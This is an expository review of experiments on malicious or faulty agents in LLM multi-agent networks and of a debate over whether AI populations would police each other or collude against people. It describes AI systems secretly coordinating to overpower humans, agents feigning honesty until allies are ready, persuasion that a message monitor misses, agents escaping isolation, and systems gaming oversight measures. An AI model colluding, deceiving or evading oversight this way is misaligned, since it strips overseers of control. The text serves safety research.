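Links seem to be more useful when agents use them to check each other's work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced mistakes into some agents' messages and compared three ways of organising a group. In a chain, A passes its work to B, who passes it to C. In a flat group, A and B exchange messages, and so do B and C. In a hierarchy, A instructs both B and C, who also talk to each other. Across four tasks and six multi-agent systems, the hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, while one of the other arrangements lost 10.5% and the other 23.7%.

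In Huang and colleagues' diagrams of the three arrangements, only the hierarchy links every pair of agents, so the best-connected group in this study was the most resilient. But the arrangements also differ in the direction of their links. In the hierarchy, for example, B and C can't correct A. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra links.

Huang and colleagues then gave every agent a way to challenge the others' work, and added an inspector that reviews and corrects all messages. These measures corrected up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. However, the inspector is also a hub, so an attacker who corrupted it would gain the position from which attacks worked best in Abedini and colleagues' tests.

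### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of language models can withstand six malicious members out of seven, far more than the classical limit of just under a third. Their main comparison used ten mathematics problems and ten safety questions on seven layouts. The one honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini.

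The six malicious agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, and answered the same questions as the honest agent. Before any discussion, 63–71% of the answers to the mathematics problems were correct, depending on the layout. Even if the honest agent got every problem right, the "malicious" ones must have been right 57–67% of the time. After the discussion, 69–87% of the answers were correct. This shows that a group of mostly competent agents can improve by talking, but it doesn't test whether the group can resist an attacker.

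On the safety questions, the weaker model was usually wrong, and the gain in accuracy depended heavily on the network's layout. In a star network, accuracy rose from 34% to 94% with the honest agent at the hub, but only from 23% to 34% with a malicious agent there.

Zheng and colleagues measured how many answers were correct, whereas the one-third limit concerns when honest agents can be sure of agreeing with each other, whatever the malicious agents do. The limit doesn't apply when there is only one honest agent, because that agent has nobody to disagree with.

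Zheng and colleagues also built a system that chooses between conflicting answers, and its results are more informative about links. A small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, uses a model's internal activity while answering to score how likely the answer is to be right. Each agent then switches to a neighbour's answer if that answer scored higher than its own. In this test, the six malicious agents ran Llama 3 8B and were always wrong, while the one honest agent ran Llama 3.1 8B and was always right.

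After the agents had compared scores, all seven had the right answer in the fully linked group and in the star with an honest hub. Only three had it in the chain, and only two in the star with a malicious hub. These counts match what would happen if the honest agent convinced only its direct neighbours. More links helped a great deal because the agents could reliably recognise the right answer, and each extra link to the honest agent let one more agent hear it.

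The same links would spread a lie if the attacker could fake its score. A real attacker would probably not let the network read its internal activity, and the scores that agents give themselves are unreliable. In tests of Self-Anchored Consensus, adversaries that claimed complete confidence misled even strong agents on competition problems.

The theorems about connectivity assume that an honest agent follows a rule, such as accepting a value only after *f* + 1 separate paths have delivered it. A language model that simply reads its neighbours' messages and answers again follows no such rule, so the experiments don't refute the theorems. The model gives some weight to whatever it reads, and a link to a liar therefore does harm that links to honest agents may not undo.

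A task with a checkable answer gives some protection, because an agent can rework the problem instead of taking its neighbours' word. In NetSafe, accuracy fell by 1–5 percentage points on mathematics, compared with 9–28 points on facts. But this helps only if the agents check, and they may not. The competition problems also had checkable answers, and the strong agents still followed the confident liars.

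### Agreeing when there is nothing to check

In some tasks, the agents only need to choose the same answer, and no answer is better than another. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers within 50 rounds. Every agent saw every message, and the game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. The agents ran on small models (Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B) in groups of 4, 8 or 16.

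With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in a valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. An ordinary program could solve this version of the problem in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest number. The models had all the links and information they needed, but they had no agreed rule for choosing a number and failed to settle on one.

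The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The success rate fell further, mostly because games ran out of time. The groups rarely ended on an invalid result, so this was sabotage rather than capture in the terms used earlier. The voting rule made sabotage easier. In a group of twelve with four malicious agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if the malicious agents never vote to stop, a single hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

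Warning Qwen3-14B agents that malicious agents might be present reduced success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even when none were.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) found a similar effect in a game called the Stag Hunt. Each of four players chooses to hunt stag or hare. A player who chooses hare always gets 3 points. A player who chooses stag gets 10 points if everyone else does too, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, every player announces one word. The researchers ran 720 games, most of them with four players and five rounds, using six models that included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

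When every player could see all the messages, all four chose stag in 70% of rounds. When the researchers let players see only their neighbours' messages and told them so, all four chose stag in 5% of rounds in a ring and in none in a star. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the players, all four chose stag in 100% of rounds in the ring and 80% in the star. El Mir and colleagues conclude that knowing messages were hidden did more harm than being unable to see them.

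This conclusion needs some caution because the second set of instructions also left out the number of players, so a player in the ring may not have known that there was anyone it couldn't hear. Changing the instructions raised the rate from 70% to 100% even when no messages were hidden. Still, a researcher who compares layouts and describes each one to the agents may partly be measuring how they react to the description.

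El Mir and colleagues also added a player that always announced "stag" and then chose hare. The group could then never succeed, because the rules require all four players to choose stag. Of the other players, 98% chose stag in the first round and 43% in the second. Qwen and Llama often kept trying to cooperate and earned an average of 0.45 points per round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare and earned 2.42. El Mir and colleagues describe these as two stable types of model, but GPT-4o doesn't fit either type well. It switched to hare for good in all 14 of its games in one group of four players, but in only 5 of 16 games with six players.

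### Rival persuaders and tipping points

Political questions also have no answer that an agent could check. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested persuasion in five networks, each copied from a real group of Twitter accounts and containing 18 to 42 agents. The agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two versions of Gemini 2.5. In 4,400 runs of ten rounds each, they discussed 55 policy statements. After each round, the researchers measured every agent's opinion from the probabilities it gave to seven possible answers, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

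Some runs had one persuader, which was always the most-followed agent. In the densest network, which had 65% of all possible links, 22–52% of the other agents moved clearly towards the persuader's view, depending on the language model. In the four sparser networks, 69–83% did. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts roughly this pattern, since an agent with more neighbours gives less weight to each.

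With two persuaders on opposite sides, the pattern reversed. In the densest network, 49–68% of agents moved towards the first persuader, compared with 37–55% in the others. It is hard to say why, because only one of the five networks was dense, and the researchers set each agent's starting opinion according to its distance from the persuaders, so the layout also determined how far each agent could move. The opinions in these runs ended up close to the model's opinions of each statement before any discussion, so the model's own leanings may have mattered more than the links.

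*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* found that many of the agents' opinions shifted, but only 0.18% of their messages openly reversed an earlier position. A monitor that only read the messages would therefore have missed most of the persuasion.

A group can also adopt a convention, such as a word everyone uses for the same thing. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which randomly paired agents each pick a word and score if their words match. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes a version that Ashery and colleagues played with small populations of language models. The agents reached a consensus without central direction, sometimes on a word an agent by itself would be unlikely to choose. Testing one agent therefore doesn't reveal which convention a population will adopt.

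An established convention can collapse if enough agents refuse to follow it. *The emergence of consensus*, a review of the theory, describes how a small committed group can switch a whole population from one convention to another, often suddenly.

A simple calculation shows why the change is sudden. Suppose any agent can meet any other, a committed minority always uses a new word, and each ordinary agent uses the word it met most often in its last five encounters. If the minority is 10% of a large population, an ordinary agent rarely meets three of its members in five encounters, and only about 1% of ordinary agents use the new word. With a minority of 15%, about 6% do. Above roughly 16.5%, each convert makes further conversions likely enough that everybody ends up using the new word.

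In this calculation, the running example's 1,000 malicious agents would fail, but 1,700 would succeed. An operator who watched how many agents used the new word would get little warning, because even a minority just below the tipping point has few followers. Passaro and colleagues, whose simulated agents also remembered five encounters, found similar or higher tipping points when all agents were linked to one another.

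### What the experiments haven't tested

Apart from the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, the experiments that compared layouts were very small. Most used four to eight agents in their main tests, and the persuasion study used at most 42. (Microsoft Research's test had more than 100, but it didn't compare layouts.) The difference between a ring lattice and an expander matters a lot with 10,000 agents, but it barely exists with six, because even in a ring of that size every agent is within three steps of every other.

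The attackers were also limited. Most were ordinary models instructed to disrupt the group or defend a wrong answer, and the researchers usually chose their positions in the network. The malicious agents in NetSafe and the Stag Hunt sent everyone the same message, and Berdoz and colleagues expressly ruled out sending different messages to different agents. The proof of the one-third limit depends on that tactic, so none of these experiments tests the limit.

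Many of the models are old. NetSafe used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, and the persuasion study used models from 2024 and 2025. The danger of a malicious hub has the best support from newer models, since Abedini and colleagues found it in all six of theirs, some of which came out in 2026. They also found that a fully linked group was much safer than a star with a malicious hub, as NetSafe had found with its wheel. El Mir and colleagues included one 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their main results held in the group that contained it. The low rate of agreement that Berdoz and colleagues measured is more likely to be out of date, because the larger of their two small models did four times as well as the smaller.

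A better test of expansion could use 100 agents rather than 10,000. If each agent has ten links, ten attackers can split the honest agents in a ring lattice into two groups of 45, while in a random-looking graph they can usually isolate only one honest agent. Ten rounds of discussion would take about 1,000 calls to a language model per question. Researchers could run both layouts with the same models and questions, first letting the agents respond freely and then giving them a voting or filtering rule. If the theory is right, the random-looking graph should have a clear advantage when the agents follow the rule, and perhaps none when they respond freely.

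## Would a large population of AI systems keep its malicious members in check?

Some researchers hope that AI systems will keep one another in check, so that people won't have to make every one of them trustworthy. The theorems about malicious minorities support this hope only by assuming much of what its critics dispute. For a population of AI systems to protect people, no single system or owner can have too much of the power, most of the systems must refuse to side with the malicious ones, and the honest systems must be able to stop a malicious one once they identify it. Even if all these conditions are met, the honest systems may protect something other than people.

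### Is power over AI spread widely enough?

The basic argument for dispersing power over AI is that a malicious agent with little power can do little harm, while a very powerful system is dangerous even if it does exactly what its owner wants, because the owner may want something terrible. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an industry in which a few private companies have the most capable models and the largest computing clusters, and training a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars.

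If that description is right, there may be no large population of AI systems to keep malicious members in check. *All Watched Over* (2026) reports little sign of change, because developers make AI more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity, so they build ever larger data centres.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a different future, a "patchwork" scenario in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that are each fairly narrow. For instance, one agent would find a company's filings, another would extract the figures, a third would analyse them, and a fourth would combine the results into a financial report. Businesses would have a reason to build such networks because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. But thousands of specialists may run on the models and servers of three or four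 companies, and those companies would then hold the power.

### Would the systems conspire?

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects the common assumption that highly capable AI systems would inevitably conspire against people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates part of an earlier technical report, lists conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy. A designer can choose most of these conditions.

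| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| it can succeed even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | they differ, and some have the job of finding faults in the others' work |
| any two of them can communicate | information moves only through a few fixed channels |
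| they meet repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes a single decision and sees little |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they know little about their shared situation |

Suppose 20 systems can deceive people only if all of them take part, and each independently has a 90% chance of taking part. The chance that all 20 do is about 12%. With 100 systems, it falls to about 1 in 38,000. Drexler proposes having some systems suggest answers while others, built differently, look for faults. Each would answer one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones.

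This arrangement needs only one honest critic, whereas seven malicious systems out of 20 are enough to prevent exact agreement. A single critic can succeed because it reports to people, who check its complaint. The method therefore works best when a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out. If people can't tell good complaints from bad ones, a single malicious critic can block every answer.

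Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they could all gain by it. Suppose two systems want incompatible things, and people will switch both off unless the systems work together to overpower them. If the systems cooperate and then toss a coin for control of everything, each has a 50% chance of getting what it wants instead of no chance. The deal is worthless to a system only if it would lose as much from the other's victory as it would gain from its own. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to train two systems to have such perfectly opposed goals.

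The systems might not have to discuss the deal. In Yudkowsky's view, each could predict how the others would reason and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People couldn't join in, because they can't predict the systems well enough. If all the systems reason alike, they either all take part or all refuse, and the chance of a conspiracy in the example above stays at 90% however many systems there are.

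Drexler answered that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. To dismiss the approach, a critic would need an argument that covers nearly every arrangement. Yudkowsky accepted that no such proof was likely, and that fairly weak systems might well fail to cooperate with each other. But he doubted that weak systems could protect the world from the stronger ones that somebody would soon build. Drexler thinks they could, by helping people plan and build defences in advance.

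Thane Ruthenis, another AI-safety researcher, argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would not need unusual powers of prediction to ally against people. He compares people to a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the nations' envoys talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so they soon learn of the offer and make each other better offers. If two AI systems exchange one message per second and consult a person once a day, they send 86,400 messages between consultations.

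Colonial powers also fought each other, and some peoples fared better than others partly because of the allies they chose, so the comparison is less one-sided than it seems. A few of the AI systems might be partly on people's side from the start, giving people potential allies. A system that handles one request and then forgets it also has no opportunity to negotiate.

The evidence so far gives some support to both sides. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market, without exchanging messages. However, sellers meet repeatedly and see each other's prices, and Drexler lists both as conditions that make collusion easier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages although they were supposed to be isolated, so designers can't assume that limits on communication will hold.

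Drexler's argument is a good reason to build groups of carefully separated systems. It gives much less reason to trust an open population, whose members message each other freely, deal with each other repeatedly and often run on the same few models. His conditions also conflict with the theorems about sparse networks, because the links that help honest agents agree can also help conspirators coordinate.

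The theorems take the number of malicious agents as given, so they can't show whether the systems would conspire. An agent that behaves perfectly until its allies are ready counts as Byzantine from the start. If Yudkowsky and Ruthenis are right, many of the 9,000 agents that look honest in the running example may be waiting for an opportunity. An auditor can find them by comparing the agents' reports on each other only if most of the agents really are honest.

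### Agents of unequal power

The one-third limit counts every agent equally, but one agent may have far more money or computing power than another. Many blockchains therefore give each member a weight, such as the amount of money it has deposited, and their guarantee requires malicious members to hold less than a fixed share of the total weight, typically a third (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023, *Swiper*). *KRNC* (2019) suggests treating an agent that owns *v* units as *v* separate agents with one unit each. With a one-third limit on weight, a network of 10,000 agents could tolerate 6,000 malicious ones if together they held only a fifth of the weight.

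But a single agent can also break the guarantee. Suppose one malicious agent holds 40% of the weight and 9,999 honest agents share the remaining 60%. In weighted systems like those *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) describes, a decision needs two-thirds of the total weight. The honest agents can't reach that alone, so the malicious agent can block every decision by staying silent.

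The large agent can also make two contradictory decisions pass. If the honest agents' weight is split evenly between two plans, the large agent can tell each side that it supports their plan, and each plan then passes with 70% of the weight.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. It would have to be above 70% to prevent contradictory decisions, but no higher than 60% to let the honest agents decide without the large one. In general, if malicious agents hold a share *s* of the weight, the threshold must satisfy

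(1 + s)/2 < threshold ≤ 1 − s

which is possible only if *s* is less than a third. As with equal agents, signatures and a known limit on message delays get around this. The honest agents could then outvote the large one, but only if more than five-sixths of their weight was on the same side.

The network could instead give every agent one vote. The large agent's vote would then hardly matter, but its owner could register thousands more agents to get more votes. The large agent would also keep its money and computing power under any voting rule.

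Weight can be very unequal in practice. Tonkikh and Freitas developed a way to turn large deposits into small whole numbers of votes, and tested it on the distribution of money in four blockchains. For Algorand, which had 42,920 participants, they needed only 293 votes to ensure that any group with less than a third of the money got less than half the votes. At least 42,627 participants therefore got no vote, partly because most of them held very little money. Konwinski's account of the AI industry suggests that computing power may be similarly concentrated.

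### Losing ground by playing fair

The balance of power can also shift without any honest agent turning malicious. In a published conversation with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, the pseudonymous AI-safety researcher plex argued that AI systems have more resources for their own growth if they devote fewer to looking after people. Unless the systems share a commitment to punish those that cheat, plex expects the less scrupulous ones to gain ground gradually until they dominate.

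Suppose the 1,000 malicious agents in the running example start with a tenth of all resources and increase them by 10% a month. The honest agents increase their resources by only 5% a month because they use some of them on safety checks. The malicious agents then hold more than a third of all resources after 33 months and more than half after 48, although they are still a tenth of the population.

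Tomašev and colleagues recognise the same danger in their proposed market for AI agents, where safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest several ways to offset this disadvantage:

- Customers would pay more for agents with a safety certificate.
- Agents would pay a tax on costs they impose on others, such as filling a shared database with useless text.
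- Insurers would charge more for riskier agents.
- Regulators would prevent any agent or group from gathering too much computing power.

All of this requires someone to judge how risky an agent is, but Tomašev and colleagues admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

Tang agreed that fair players lose if nobody can punish cheats, and proposed developing that ability in stages. Communities would first learn to control today's systems, such as the algorithms that recommend posts on social media, and use them to help people cooperate. They would build more powerful systems only after that, each limited to looking after one community. Communities that could defend themselves would adopt the rules first, and larger players would later enforce them more widely. Tang cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone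 layer, as a precedent. Governments committed to it before replacements for those chemicals were economically viable at scale.

plex doubted that this precedent applied, because those chemicals were worth far less than advanced AI. An AI system without limits would earn more than one with them, and its owner could hide the difference more cheaply than others could detect it. Tang hoped that public measures of what people want would reveal when a system was drifting away from it. plex thought such measures might buy time, but expected more capable systems to learn to score well on them while neglecting people.

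Tang and plex also disagreed about how many of the main players have to obey the rules. Tang thought that enough large players acting together could restrain the rest. But plex thought that cheating is a matter of degree, so a player can gain an advantage by breaking the rules slightly more than its rivals without anyone noticing. Tang's plan therefore needs inspections that catch small violations, and neither of them claimed to have such inspections.

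### From verdict to enforcement

Suppose the 9,000 honest agents in the running example all agree on which 1,000 are malicious. They still have to stop those 1,000, and the theorems about agreement don't help with that.

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, every agent has an identifier linked to its legal owner and a reputation based on its past behaviour. It must also deposit money before taking on high-risk tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the agent loses its deposit, and the market can revoke its identifier. "Circuit breakers" slow down or stop trading when, for instance, the number of transactions suddenly jumps. Some of the triggers for intervention are secret, so that agents can't stay just below them.

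These penalties work on agents that need the market, but an agent with its own computers and customers can carry on without an identifier. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore separate the market from the open internet and from real financial systems, except for a few monitored channels. But the market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that allows this could also let a dangerous agent out. Enforcement also requires some central control, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

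Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, argues for an open, decentralised network like the one he and his colleagues are building at the AI project SingularityNET. He expects advanced AI to run eventually on ordinary computers, where no government could contain it. He argues that an open network would let many people inspect the systems' reasoning and repair faults, and that it would stay ahead of any breakaway group because each new participant would help to improve it.

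If somebody copied part of the network and ran it privately, the other members could no longer control it. Goertzel calls this "forking", and in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* he proposes a way to make it hard:

1. The network learns from experience in many fields which step of reasoning to try next. Goertzel considers this the hardest part of logical reasoning.
2. It splits this knowledge into secret shares and spreads them over many machines.
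3. The machines work out each next step together, without any of them seeing the complete knowledge.

A thief would find no complete file to copy. Riskier tasks would need approval from more machines, and the system would use slow cryptography only to choose steps.

This is a design with some early mathematics, and it depends on the whole network being far more capable than any part that somebody could steal. Goertzel lists other weaknesses. An attacker could train an imitation on the network's outputs, or find the secret knowledge in a carelessly kept log. A new network has little such knowledge to protect. A coalition large enough to meet the rules can use the network for harm, and so can anyone who registers enough fake machines.

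Even if nobody can copy the whole network, a much weaker system may still be dangerous. Goertzel concedes that an AI a tenth as intelligent as the network might be able to help terrorists make a biological weapon. Defenders have to cover every field, because attackers need only a brief advantage in one.

A large honest majority therefore helps most when harm is slow, visible or reversible. Suppose malicious agents make 1,000 attempts to cause harm and honest agents stop 99.9% of them. On average, one attempt succeeds. A bank can refund the victim of a theft, but the release of an engineered virus may kill millions of people. Dispersing power may make such an attack more likely, because it gives more agents the means to carry it out.

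### Harm without a malicious agent

A network can also harm people while all its members follow their instructions. Suppose 10,000 agents each set the rent for one landlord, with instructions to earn as much as possible. They may all learn that rents stay high as long as nobody undercuts the others. No agent lies or departs from its instructions, so all 10,000 are honest in the sense used here, but tenants pay more. Better fault tolerance wouldn't help the tenants and could even protect the high rents from an outsider trying to disrupt them.

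It also matters who makes the decisions that the network carries out. Goertzel acknowledges that the richest members can take control of a network in which influence depends on money. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and *All Watched Over* asks who would rule that country, the AI itself or the company that owns the data centre. In either case, a perfectly fault-tolerant network would carry out the ruler's bad decisions as reliably as the good ones.

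People could also lose control gradually, without anybody taking it from them. plex expects people to hand decisions to AI systems one after another, because the systems can make them more cheaply or conveniently, until people have little influence left. Even a rule that every powerful AI system must support 100,000 people might not be enough to protect them, because competition would push each system to do so as cheaply as it could. Tang's community systems address the gradual loss of control more directly than fault tolerance does, because they are meant to help people make decisions together. plex still doubts that people would keep their influence over systems far more capable than themselves.

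Tomašev and colleagues recommend requiring human approval for important actions as a safeguard, but they warn that people may be unable to keep up. If each of 10,000 agents asks for one approval a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take about 104 people working eight hours a day. If each agent asks once a minute, day and night, the checks would take 150,000 people working the same hours. The operator could have other AI systems do most of the checking, but people would then depend on those systems not to collude with the agents.
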